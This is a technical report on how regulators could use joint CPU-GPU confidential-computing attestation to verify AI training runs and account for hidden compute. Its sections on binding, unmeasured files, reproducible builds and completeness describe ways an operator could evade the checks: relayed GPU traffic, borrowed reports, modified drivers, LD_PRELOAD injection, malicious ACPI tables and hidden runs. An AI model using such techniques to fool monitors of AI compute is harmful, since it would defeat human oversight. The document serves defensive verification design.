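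In the 41-billion-parameter example, the CVM holds 82 GB of new weights in private memory after the CPU has updated the model, and the GPU cannot read that memory. Software in the CVM encrypts the weights piece by piece and copies them into a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine fetches each piece, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Gradients return the same way under a different key. The operator can see or block the encrypted data, but any change to it fails the check.

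Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data takes between the CVM and the GPU. Encryption covered the contents of the driver's commands, but the pointers that show which command to read next were in unencrypted, writable memory. They concluded that an attacker might use these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Some signals that the driver uses to detect when a task has finished also lacked protection. They reported these problems to NVIDIA.

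A cloud customer would worry that the exposed information reveals something about the workload. Skipped or repeated commands matter more for an inspection, because the prover could want the GPU to deviate from what the approved program requested. The researchers did not show that anyone could alter a training run this way. They also could not see inside CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on GPUs, which handles most of the training traffic, so their account of how it protects the GPU's programs and data is informed speculation.

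### Links between GPUs

Training a large model requires the GPUs in a server to exchange data constantly over NVLink. Hopper GPUs can share one CVM in a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts their traffic with the CPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone with equipment on the NVLink connections could observe or change the data. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts both the PCIe link and the NVLink connections between GPUs.

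NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe another arrangement, in which a server hosts several CVMs with one GPU each. A server with eight GPUs could then need eight CPU quotes, and the regulator would have to match each quote to the right GPU.

### What the GPU signs

The GPU's report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, a random number supplied by whoever requested the report, and the version numbers of the driver and the startup firmware. The software that checks the report, called a verifier, uses the version numbers to download signed lists of correct measurements from NVIDIA. It also checks with another NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The GPU fails attestation if any measurement differs from the lists.

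After a successful check, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to a "ready" state in which it accepts work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a stronger process, in which the GPU itself releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. In the process that Gu and colleagues traced, the driver and GPU already have their keys by the time attestation succeeds, and the CVM's software controls whether the process continues. A regulator would therefore need to examine that software.

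The GPU's report does not identify the training program, the model or the data, so evidence about the program has to come from the CPU's measurements.

### Collecting and checking the two reports

A regulator could request a CPU quote and a GPU report separately, but several companies now offer joint attestation. Intel runs a service called Trust Authority, which Intel (2026) describes as follows:

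1. A client program in the CVM obtains a TDX quote and asks the NVIDIA driver for a report from each GPU.
2. The client sends everything to Trust Authority in one request, which can cover up to eight GPUs.
3. Trust Authority checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's lists and returns a signed result, called a token.
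5. Trust Authority checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token, places the token inside its own, and signs the whole.

If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no token. Customers can check the GPU reports with a local program instead, but the program still needs NVIDIA's measurement lists and certificate information.

The regulator can also check the CPU evidence itself. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat described an attestation server called Trustee that checks TDX or SEV-SNP evidence with built-in software and sends only the GPU evidence to NRAS. Trustee releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts a program, only if both the CPU and the GPU pass. The regulator could use this to enforce the rules in advance by encrypting something the training run needs and releasing the key only to an approved CVM with approved GPUs.

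| Arrangement | Who checks the CPU | Who checks the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | NVIDIA, or a local program using NVIDIA's lists |
| Red Hat's Trustee | Whoever runs the Trustee server | NVIDIA |
| Separate checks | The regulator, using Intel's or AMD's certificates | NVIDIA, or a local program using NVIDIA's lists |

### What the combined token contains

Each service has had its own token format, so a regulator that deals with several would need software for each. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards but has not adopted this draft as one.

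The token has a section for the TDX processor, another for the software in the CVM, and one for each GPU. Together they include these fields:

| Part of the token | Examples of its contents |
|---|---|
| Whole platform | Overall result, expiry time, and whether the parts are bound to one another |
| TDX processor | MRTD, the four runtime registers, firmware status, and an identifier for the physical machine |
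| CVM software | Whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and the operating system |
| Each GPU | Whether the signature and random number were correct, and which measurements matched NVIDIA's lists |

The draft's sample token shows why a regulator should read more than the overall result. The overall result and the TDX processor's result are both "affirming", the format's term for a pass. But the processor's firmware status is "OutOfDate", and the token lists two Intel security advisories that apply to it. The GPU section is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its firmware. The sample only illustrates the format, but a real service could apply an equally lenient policy, so the regulator should write its own and apply it to the individual fields.

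Two of the draft's assumptions fit training poorly. One is that the hardware stays the same after setup, which the draft has to assume because the token describes the machine only as it was when the reports were made. The sample token is valid for eight hours, during which an operator could add or remove a GPU. The draft requires operators to block such changes, but in an inspection the prover might be the one making them.

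The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This can suit a customer who runs a separate small model on each GPU, but training usually splits the work across all of them. A regulator could not use this token alone to establish that data passing between the GPUs was protected. Kostal and colleagues kept both assumptions in their July 2026 revision, which mainly gave Azure-specific fields more general names.

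### Does this GPU belong to this CVM?

The CPU's quote and the GPU's report are signed with different companies' keys, and neither normally identifies the other device. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not tie their reports to a specific virtual machine. An operator could therefore run an approved CVM on one server, take a genuine GPU report from another, and present both as evidence about one machine. Joint attestation requires proof that both come from the same machine, which engineers call binding.

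The draft from Kostal and colleagues has an optional field that is "true" if all the parts are provably bound to one another, and can otherwise be "false" or "unknown". The draft does not specify how a service should determine the value, so the regulator would have to learn what the service checked before relying on a "true".

Using the same random number in both reports shows that both are new, but not that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine, because the operator could forward the number to a GPU anywhere.

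A better method is to put a hash of the GPU's report inside the CPU's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of machines that does something similar, and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes. Each CVM combines the NVIDIA report with information about the machine and embeds the result in the quote's field for data supplied by the CVM. That field has room for only 64 bytes, so a full report would have to go in as a hash. For a server with eight GPUs, the CVM could compute

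$$\text{REPORTDATA} = \text{SHA512}\big(n \,\|\, K \,\|\, \text{SHA384}(G_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \text{SHA384}(G_8)\big),$$

where $n$ is the regulator's random number, $K$ is the public key for the regulator's connection, and $G_1$ to $G_8$ are the GPU reports. SHA512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The regulator would receive the eight reports separately, check each one, and repeat the calculation. If the operator replaced a report after the CPU signed the quote, the result would no longer match.

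However, the hash shows only that software in the CVM had those eight reports when it requested the quote. One of them might have come from a GPU in another building. The encrypted session gives the regulator the missing evidence that the CVM is using the GPUs that signed the reports. The driver authenticates the GPU, agrees on keys with it, and fetches the report over the same session. Only the GPU with those keys can read the CVM's data.

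GPU attestation depends heavily on the driver. If the operator attaches an ordinary GPU to the CVM, an unmodified driver cannot open a session with it, and the attestation fails. But if the operator modifies the driver to accept the ordinary GPU and use a report from elsewhere, the GPU report will look valid. The regulator can catch this only if the CPU's measurements cover the driver.

The operator might also leave the driver unmodified and relay its PCIe traffic to a confidential GPU in another server. The session would still work, and the CVM's computation would run on the GPU that signed the report. The regulator would be right about what that GPU computed but wrong about its location, which matters if inspectors are counting chips at each site.

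To rely on the reported binding, the regulator must therefore trust the CVM's kernel, the NVIDIA driver, the client that collects the reports, and any program that can replace them. The regulator must also trust the GPU's firmware to keep the session keys secret. For this reason, *C8s* describes the CPU as the trust anchor for the GPU.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain to the AI program. The CPU's attestation covers a custom module in the CVM's kernel. The module requests the GPU attestation, and a separate service checks the CPU and GPU reports together. The module then hashes the AI program as it runs, and the service releases the program's decryption keys only if the hash is correct. *ENCLAVEX* adds this step because administrators of Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, can open a command line with full privileges inside an attested CVM. The design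 keeps the program's keys from those administrators, but a regulator would also need to stop them from starting a second program on the same GPU.

### A signature from the server itself

Engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA have proposed another form of binding, in which a security chip on the server signs for the whole machine (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, draft, September 2026). The chip signs one token that contains its own measurements and a hash of the evidence from every listed device, such as a GPU or network card. All the evidence must include the same random number, and each device's signature remains intact for the verifier to check.

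The program that collects this evidence can be untrusted because it cannot forge the signatures. However, it can leave out a device, and the token will still have a valid signature. To detect the omission, the verifier needs a trusted list of the devices the server should contain. The verifier can also use this list to check that the GPU labeled number three has the identity expected in that position.

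Sun and colleagues note that their format does not prove which physical slot a device occupies or prevent PCIe traffic from being relayed. It also does not cover attestation by a cloud customer's CVM. The draft could help a regulator check a server against an inventory, but the regulator would still need the CVM's evidence to learn which software used the GPUs.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How an operator could still cheat |
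|---|---|---|
| The same random number in both reports | Both reports are new | Forward the number to a GPU in another server |
| A hash of the GPU report in the CPU's quote | Software in the CVM had that report | Run modified software that accepts a borrowed report |
| An encrypted session, opened by an approved driver | The CVM is exchanging data with the GPU that signed the report | Relay the traffic to a GPU at another site |
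| A token signed by the server's security chip | The chip signed for this set of device reports | Leave out a device, if the verifier has no inventory |

### A test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes how it tried to build a complete chain of evidence on early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's joint attestation service did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the CPU and GPU attestations by hand.

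An attestation server ran inside the CVM. A client outside sent it a random number and received a new certificate and a TDX quote. The quote contained the random number and a hash of the certificate, and the client checked the quote in the usual way.

The client then opened an encrypted connection to the server and confirmed that it used the same certificate. The client asked for a GPU attestation over this connection. The server checked that confidential mode was on, development mode was off and the GPU was ready, then obtained a token from the GPU attestation. The client checked the token with NRAS and sent its workload over the same connection.

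The certificate links the two attestations because the quote shows which CVM holds the certificate's key, and the GPU token arrives over a connection that uses that key. But the server in the CVM chose the random number for the GPU, so the client relied on that server to ensure that the GPU's report was new and came from the attached GPU. In an inspection, the regulator should choose this number as well.

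The attestations generally worked as intended, but CENSUS found several gaps in what an outsider could check:

- The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session. CENSUS recommends checking the driver through the CPU's attestation, for example with a hash of the whole file system.
- The team could reproduce the launch measurement of Google's virtual firmware with a Google tool, but Google did not publish the firmware's source code. They could confirm which firmware was running without being able to inspect what it did.
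- They rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and obtained the correct hash. They found no equivalent way to rebuild the TDX module, so they had to accept its measurement on trust.
- Intel can derive the private key that certifies a server's attestation key. It could therefore sign an altered quote that would pass a client's signature checks. CENSUS thought this unlikely, but a state that distrusts Intel might not.

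The driver gap matters most for binding. In the test setup, a script installed the NVIDIA driver when the CVM first started. The measurement that the team exactly reproduced covered the kernel, its startup files and its settings, so it probably did not cover a driver installed later. A CVM for inspections should include the driver in its measured image or record the driver's hash before loading it.

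CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. The team advises clients to compare the service's token with the original quote, since otherwise they are trusting the service rather than the hardware. Some attestation failures may not involve cheating. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* page warns that GPU attestation can fail because one measurement does not match, and that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. A regulator would need a way to tell such faults from cheating, perhaps by requiring a restart and a new report before the training run can continue.

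### Giving a device direct access to private memory

With staging buffers, the CPU must encrypt and copy everything it sends, which slows transfers. Developers must also find every piece of data that needs protection, and they can easily miss some, as the unprotected command pointers show. Newer processors can instead let a GPU or network card access the CVM's private memory. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) calls this device assignment. The draft defines a format for the evidence that the device must provide about its identity, firmware and configuration.

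Three standards work together. SPDM authenticates the device, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins and leaves a CVM. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O).

A GPU would join a CVM in this order:

1. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the CVM, but the GPU cannot yet access private memory.
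2. A trusted security manager on the CPU's side uses SPDM to obtain the GPU's certificates and measurements.
3. The manager checks this evidence against its policy and passes it to the CVM.
4. Software in the CVM makes the final decision to accept or reject the GPU.
5. If the CVM accepts it, the GPU can read and write private memory over the encrypted link.

The processor enforces the result with its IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can reach. With TDX Connect, the TDX module manages the address tables for private memory, and a mark on each PCIe message shows that the message comes from a trusted device. With SEV-TIO, the IOMMU checks a protected table of devices and their security settings. The same process works for a network card.

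For attestation, direct assignment mainly changes which components connect the GPU to the CVM. With staging buffers, the regulator depends on the NVIDIA driver to open a session with the right GPU. With direct assignment, trusted components of the processor also authenticate the GPU and control its access to memory, which should make it much harder to pass off one GPU as another by modifying the driver. The regulator must still examine the CVM's software, because that software controls which devices the CVM accepts and what it reports about them to the regulator.

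Giving a network card direct access to private memory also adds the card to the trusted computing base. A network card normally handles data that the CVM has already encrypted, so flawed firmware on the card would expose little. With direct access, the card could read or change the training program's data, so the regulator would have to check its firmware too. The CVM would still need to encrypt traffic to other servers, since IDE protects only the PCIe link.

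The token has to show which method a GPU used. The format from Kostal and colleagues includes a purpose field for this, set to "CC-Bounce-Buffer" in the sample, so that nobody can present a report made for one purpose as evidence for another. The format has no section for network cards. In a DGX B300, the cluster network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so a regulator who wants evidence about that connection would need separate reports from the cards.

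Support for direct assignment was still incomplete in 2026. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, while Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February. On machines with that driver, the evidence that a GPU belongs to a CVM still depends on the driver and on whether the CPU measured that driver.

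## What can a verifier conclude about host computation from a joint attestation?

A joint attestation identifies a server's CPU and GPUs, their firmware, and the software that the CVM loaded. It doesn't show what happened during the training run, such as which batches the CPU prepared or how it updated the weights. To learn that, a regulator has to infer what the software must have done or rely on a log that the software kept.

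Companies developed the technology for cloud customers, who already know what their own programs do. A regulator inspecting a developer wants to know what a program that the developer chose did.

Private AI services fall between these cases. WhatsApp, for example, summarizes messages in CVMs designed to keep out its parent company, Meta. Users did not write the software, so they depend on outside reviewers to examine it. Their phones check the attestation before sending any messages. Gloria Z considers how a regulator could reuse this arrangement, for example by requiring the software to log every run. She divides the regulator's task into checking that a company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the company has declared all its work. Joint attestation can help with the first two, but it provides no evidence about computation outside the attested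 machine.

### From genuine chips to a trustworthy log

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a log of a training run. The regulator can rely on the log only if every row of this table holds:

| What the regulator needs to establish | Evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The CPU and GPUs are genuine and run acceptable firmware | Certificates, signatures and version numbers in the reports | Someone forged a report, or the firmware has an unknown flaw |
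| The CVM loaded software that the regulator knows | The launch measurement and the record of later software | A file that affects the software is missing from the measurement |
| Only that software controlled the host's arithmetic and the GPUs' commands | Memory isolation on the CPU, confidential mode on the GPUs, and the encrypted session between them | The isolation has a gap, such as the unprotected command pointers on the H100 |
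| The software runs only approved programs and logs their work correctly | The regulator's own review of the code | The review missed a bug, or a feature that lets the developer run something else |
| The log came from that software | A signature by a key whose hash is in the CPU's quote | The software leaked the key |

The third row brings the host inside the governance boundary. If only the approved software could use the CVM's private memory and its session with the GPUs, only that software could have calculated the optimizer's updates or launched kernels. But the hardware provides no evidence for the fourth row.

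The log itself can be simple. When the approved software starts, it creates a signing key and puts a hash of the public half in the quote. After optimizer step $t$, it could add an entry such as

$$L_t = H\big(L_{t-1} \,\|\, t \,\|\, H(x_t) \,\|\, H(g_t) \,\|\, H(w_t)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $x_t$ is the batch, $g_t$ the gradients and $w_t$ the new weights. As with the runtime registers, the developer cannot alter a step without changing every later entry.

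Offloading makes this log easier to produce, because the gradients and weights already pass through system memory. In the 41-billion-parameter example, hashing both would require reading another 164 GB per step, which would take at least 0.16 seconds at 1 TB per second. The software could save time by hashing the weights only at checkpoints. If the GPUs run the optimizer, the gradients normally never reach the host, so the log has to rely on hashes that a GPU program calculates.

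Developers usually shuffle their training data, which makes it harder to compare a log with an approved dataset. *PAL*M* (2026), a framework for attesting to the properties of large generative models, uses incremental multiset hashes to track datasets through processing and training. Software can add records to such a hash one at a time, in any order, and get the same result. A regulator could therefore check that a run used the approved records without knowing their order.

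### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues set out how records like these could support an international agreement. Their protocol relies on secure boot in both the AI chips and the CPUs, with confidential computing as an option. It has four main steps:

1. The developer loads a workload and declares whether it is training or inference. The declaration also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
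2. The system software checks this declaration against the code, the data moving through the cluster, or both.
3. The system software checks the model, data and code against the rules, for example by running a safety evaluation.
4. The chips sign the workload certificate.

The system software can run the checks itself, or sign a log that the verifier tests later on a trusted machine. The verifier can also run its tests under confidential computing to keep some of its methods secret from the developer.

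The declaration is hard to check because a developer could label one block of memory as the model's weights while training a different model in another block, or hide the trained weights in harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at how data moves, since real weights take part in the operations that combine results across chips. But they list this check as an unsolved research problem when a developer deliberately disguises the code, model or data.

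They also describe a trick in which the training code ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with previously calculated values that the developer has hidden in the training data. An offloaded optimizer would be a natural place to do this, because the inspector expects the CPU to write new weights at every step. The certificate would be genuine, and repeating the run with the same code and data would produce the same weights, so the regulator would have to find the trick in the code.

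The software route that Petrie and Aarne describe, which runs checks in protected environments on the host CPUs, could start sooner. Auditors would first read the complete logs, but automated checks could later let developers keep their methods private. The software could give developers a programming interface that blocks forbidden workloads, or infer what a program does from its code and usage data. It could also test a developer's specific claim about why a run complies. If the run passes, the software uses a key in the protected environment to sign a certificate that reveals only the result.

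Joint attestation with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) can document a compliant run, but it cannot force the developer to carry one out or prevent them from running other software on the same chips.

### Systems that already produce certificates

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a training certificate system that the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security released in 2024. A virtual TPM measures the machine's software as it boots. AICert then records hashes of the training code, settings, data and finished weights, and the TPM signs the record. The proof of concept covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Support for Azure's confidential GPUs was still planned, so the GPU itself apparently signed nothing. No third party had audited the system.

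On AICert's website, Mithril Security describes the tool as proof of a model's origin. Someone else still has to inspect the code, the data and AICert itself. Aguirre and Millet overstate what the tool can do when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project had not addressed how to detect poisoned models and datasets.

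EQTY Lab's product, Verifiable Compute, uses joint protection. According to EQTY Lab (2024), it runs in TDX machines with H100 or H200 GPUs, records all the code and data used in training and inference, and can halt a system that fails a required check. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk by Morrison (2025), described a demonstration on MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. The certificates linked the model's training, tuning, benchmark tests and inference, and an auditor could check the benchmark results without repeating the work or seeing the data.

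Morrison, who works for EQTY Lab, said that the cost was about 10 percent of the computing cost and that the product adds proof of correctness. Hashes show which code and data went into a computation, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the code was correct. MindEye 2 is a research model, far smaller than the models whose training a treaty would probably cover.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) focuses on checking a finished model against the rules. An auditor loads encrypted test code and questions into an AWS Nitro enclave, an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's cloud, and the model's owner loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, code and questions. Neither party has to show its material to the other. When people use the model later, another enclave can confirm that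 the model has the same hash as the one that passed.

All of the model's arithmetic in this prototype ran on the host, so the attestation covered the entire computation, but inference was very slow. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters processed 500 prompts per benchmark at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches their price for a CPU without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48.

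The design closest to offloaded training comes from *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which aims to certify privacy-preserving training on older GPUs. A protected environment holds the model and the optimizer's data. At each step it sends the current weights to an untrusted GPU, receives the gradients and updates the model. It also audits a secret selection of steps and ends the run if the GPU's gradients are too far from the correct ones. The final certificate states that every audited step followed the declared procedure.

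If the software audits 1 percent of steps at random, an operator who falsifies 500 steps has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies a single step has a 99 percent chance. Audits would also take a lot of processor time. In the 41-billion-parameter example, the two host CPUs would need almost 14 minutes at their theoretical peak to repeat a step that takes the GPUs 14 seconds, so they could check at most about one step in 60.

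### Two images with valid reports

Suppose a developer has two B300 servers with genuine chips, current firmware and debugging turned off. The first boots a locked image that contains a Linux kernel, the GPU driver and version 7 of the training program. The program accepts only data files on an approved list and logs every optimizer step. Nobody can log in to this server. The second boots a general-purpose Linux image like those cloud companies offer, with remote login, a package manager and Python.

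The regulator knows the expected measurements of both images. Both CPU quotes pass every check, and so do all 16 GPU reports. But the regulator can draw very different conclusions about the two hosts:

| Question | Locked training image | General Linux image |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone outside the CVM read or change its memory? | No, if the hardware protections held | No, if the hardware protections held |
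| Which program updated the weights? | Version 7 | Unknown |
| Which commands did the GPUs receive? | Those that version 7 issues | Any that the developer chose |
| Can the regulator rely on the log? | Yes, if the review of the image was sound | No, because the developer could have written it by hand |

On the general image, the developer could log in a minute after the quote and start a program that mixes in gradients from an undeclared run, and the next quote could look just like the last one.

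Linux can record the hash of each program before starting it, which helps the regulator identify which programs ran on the host. However, the Python interpreter has the same hash whichever script it runs, so the regulator would also need the hashes of every script, library and settings file. It would also need assurance that the developer could not switch off the recording.

Even on the locked image, a bug could let an attacker change the program while it runs, and data can also change after it is measured. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervised testing of generative models, hashes the weights once per run and each input and output as it occurs. If someone replaced the weights after they were hashed, every later record in that run would identify the wrong model.

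*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) addresses such changes with a system called EVOLVE. It rewrites a program so that most memory writes pass through a small monitor in the CVM's virtual firmware, as do calls to functions that the program selects as it runs. The monitor checks whether each write or call belongs to the operation the verifier requested, and changes a flag from 1 to 0 if one does not. The attestation includes this flag and hashes of the operation's input and output.

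In tests on Intel TDX, requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. Offloaded training would be much more demanding. In the 41-billion-parameter example, Adam writes at least 123 billion numbers per step, so the monitor would have to check nearly 8 billion writes even if the CPU writes 16 numbers at a time. EVOLVE also works on source code, so in its current form it could not monitor NVIDIA's closed software.

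### Files that escape the measurement

How far a verifier can trust a locked image depends on what its launch measurement covers. Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the requirement that the measurement cover every component that influences the software's behavior. This is separate from the completeness of a company's declarations, because the measurement can miss a component even on a fully declared machine.

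Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for such gaps in WhatsApp's system, which uses AMD SEV-SNP processors and H100 GPUs. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them serious, found in 12 engineer-weeks. Several would have let a Meta employee defeat the protections while the attestation stayed valid.

One serious problem was that each CVM read a disk of configuration files from the host as it started, and no measurement covered the disk. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. The Linux variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library first. An employee could have added a malicious library to the disk, set this variable, and taken control of the service. In a training CVM, the same method could replace the function that applies Adam's update, and the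 launch measurement would still match version 7.

Another involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies them at startup, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs. Trail of Bits built a table for a fake device, and the program in it wrote a chosen value to a chosen address in the CVM's memory. Again, the launch measurement did not change.

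The team also found that Meta's hashes of private files, such as prompts, left out the file names. Someone could rename the files without changing the hash, so that the system used the prompt for short conversations on long ones. A training log with the same flaw might not reveal that a developer had swapped the training data with the test data.

A developer can mislead a regulator by changing settings, without any malicious code. Suppose version 7 reads the location of its starting weights from an unmeasured file. The developer could point it to a model from a secret training run, and the log would accurately record every update from the first step onward without revealing the earlier training. To prevent this, the software would have to record a hash of the starting weights, or generate the weights itself from a random number the regulator supplies.

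Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four more, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The CVM now rejects dangerous environment variables, and a custom bootloader checks the ACPI tables. Trail of Bits advises measuring everything the CVM loads or else treating it as hostile. Following this advice is harder in an inspection than at WhatsApp, where the auditors had Meta's full cooperation and access to its source code.

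### Closing the gaps

A CVM can bring its settings into the measurement through a chain of hashes. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, October 2026 edition) describes one such chain. The startup files in the launch measurement contain the main file system's hash and check the file system against it before use. Software in the file system then checks each application's hash before loading the application. Gloria Z describes a similar approach at Tinfoil, a private AI company, where the kernel's startup options commit the CVM to a particular configuration file. A startup program enforces the file's requirements and collects the GPU attestations.

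AI programs often compile GPU kernels while they run, so some code does not exist at launch. A regulator would need the software to hash each new kernel or accept only kernels compiled in advance. Meta publishes the hash of its compiled-kernel cache as a separate entry in a public log.

Smaller images leave fewer files to check. Gloria Z recommends removing package managers, command lines and remote login. Meta has removed all extra kernel modules except the GPU drivers. It has also removed the CVM's network interfaces, so data passes to the host through a few controlled channels. A large training run could not do without network interfaces, because its servers exchange gradients over fast network cards throughout.

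The regulator must also connect the measured image to the source code. In a reproducible build, the developer fixes the version of every tool and library, and anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. Meta could not offer reproducible builds at the time of the audit. Hess and colleagues describe how an employee could have exploited this by altering the bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches those 4 bytes takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible on one computer. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and reviewers who had only the finished file would probably miss the change.

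Meta has since automated its builds and keeps a verifiable record of the source behind each file, but Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility remained difficult. Such records are a reasonable substitute for reproducibility if the regulator trusts whoever runs the build system. In an inspection, the developer might run it, so the regulator would want to run the build itself or use an independent service. Even then, the regulator could not rebuild NVIDIA's closed libraries from source and could check only that they match the files NVIDIA distributes.

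### When the code changes every day

A training team may edit its code many times a day. If the regulator has to approve each version in advance, an engineer who finds a bug during a run must stop the run, rebuild the image, wait for approval and restart from a checkpoint. Thousands of GPUs might sit idle in the meantime.

Meta's release process suggests a way to shorten the wait. Meta releases a new base image every week and updates the application separately in a container, a package that holds a program and its libraries. Software in the base image measures the container and includes the result in every attestation. A regulator could review the base image thoroughly and let developers change the container whenever they like, provided the base image records each version. The regulator could read the container's code afterwards, perhaps only for the largest runs.

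This gives up some of the assurance of the locked image, because nobody reviews the training program before it runs. The program could overwrite the weights with hidden values, and the regulator might not discover this until months later. To limit the risk, the base image could do the most sensitive work itself. With an offloaded optimizer, for example, it could hold the weights, apply Adam's update and write the log, while the container supplied only the gradients. Developers could then change the model's code and data processing freely, but would need approval to try a new optimizer. A dishonest program could still supply false gradients to steer the weights toward a model trained elsewhere, so the regulator would also need to recalculate a sample of the gradients.

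## How would a verifier know that nothing ran outside the attested machines?

Even if the regulator has reviewed the locked image thoroughly and can rely on every line of its log, the log describes only one CVM and the GPUs attached to it. The processor isolates CVMs from one another as well as from the hypervisor, so the approved software cannot see what else is running on the server. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second CVM that uses a different model or bypasses the monitoring, and the first CVM's report would look the same.

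The regulator also needs completeness, the assurance that no relevant computation went unreported. Gloria Z treats it as an upper bound on the computing resources missing from a company's declarations, which is practical because no inspector could show that the missing amount is exactly zero. Baker and colleagues divide the task into accounting for everything that known data centers do and checking for hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

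### Where unreported work could run

A second virtual machine on the same server can use any GPUs that are not assigned to the first. If the joint attestation covers all eight GPUs in a B300 server, the second virtual machine has only CPU cores and system memory. If it covers only four, the regulator learns nothing from it about the rest. Similarly, a CVM that ran for 20 hours of a day provides no evidence about what its GPUs did during the other four hours.

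Some of the host's cores and memory may never belong to any CVM. The hypervisor and the server's own operating system use some of them, and the CVM's report covers neither the hypervisor nor that operating system. Software in the CVM can measure its share of the memory, because both TDX and SEV-SNP record a single owner for each physical page. If a CVM has accepted 1.9 TB on a server with 2 TB, about 100 GB is left for everything else, which is too little for the 492 GB of optimizer data in the 41-billion-parameter example. This check works only if the regulator knows how much memory the server really contains. Processor time is harder to measure, because the hypervisor can pause the CVM's virtual processors and the CVM can only estimate the lost time, for example by timing a known calculation.

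A server in the next rack that never attests produces no evidence, even if it exchanges data with servers that do attest. The same is true of processors at another site, in another country or on a rented cloud.

### How small a gap matters

Gloria Z wrote her June 2026 post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty to restrict AI development. The treaty has a "strict threshold" of $10^{24}$ operations. She considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, where every GPU appears fully occupied with approved work but 1 percent of the capacity goes elsewhere. The hidden work would reach the threshold in

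$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01\times10^{4}\times10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

She rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate. Newer chips would not change the estimate much. A B300 peaks at $2.25\times10^{15}$ operations per second, and at 40 percent of that rate the hidden run would take about 129 days. With $10^{24}$ operations, a developer could train the 41-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens.

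By the same formula, a regulator must limit the unreported share of this data center to about 0.3 percent to rule out a hidden run of this size within a year. That is 32 GPUs, or four of the 1,250 servers.

The 2,500 Xeon host CPUs in 1,250 B300 servers have a combined theoretical peak of about $3.8\times10^{17}$ operations per second, almost four times the hidden GPU capacity in Gloria Z's example. They would run far below that peak in training, but even at a tenth of it they would pass the threshold in about ten months. Hidden GPUs are still the more likely route, but a regulator enforcing such a low threshold would also have to account for the CPUs.

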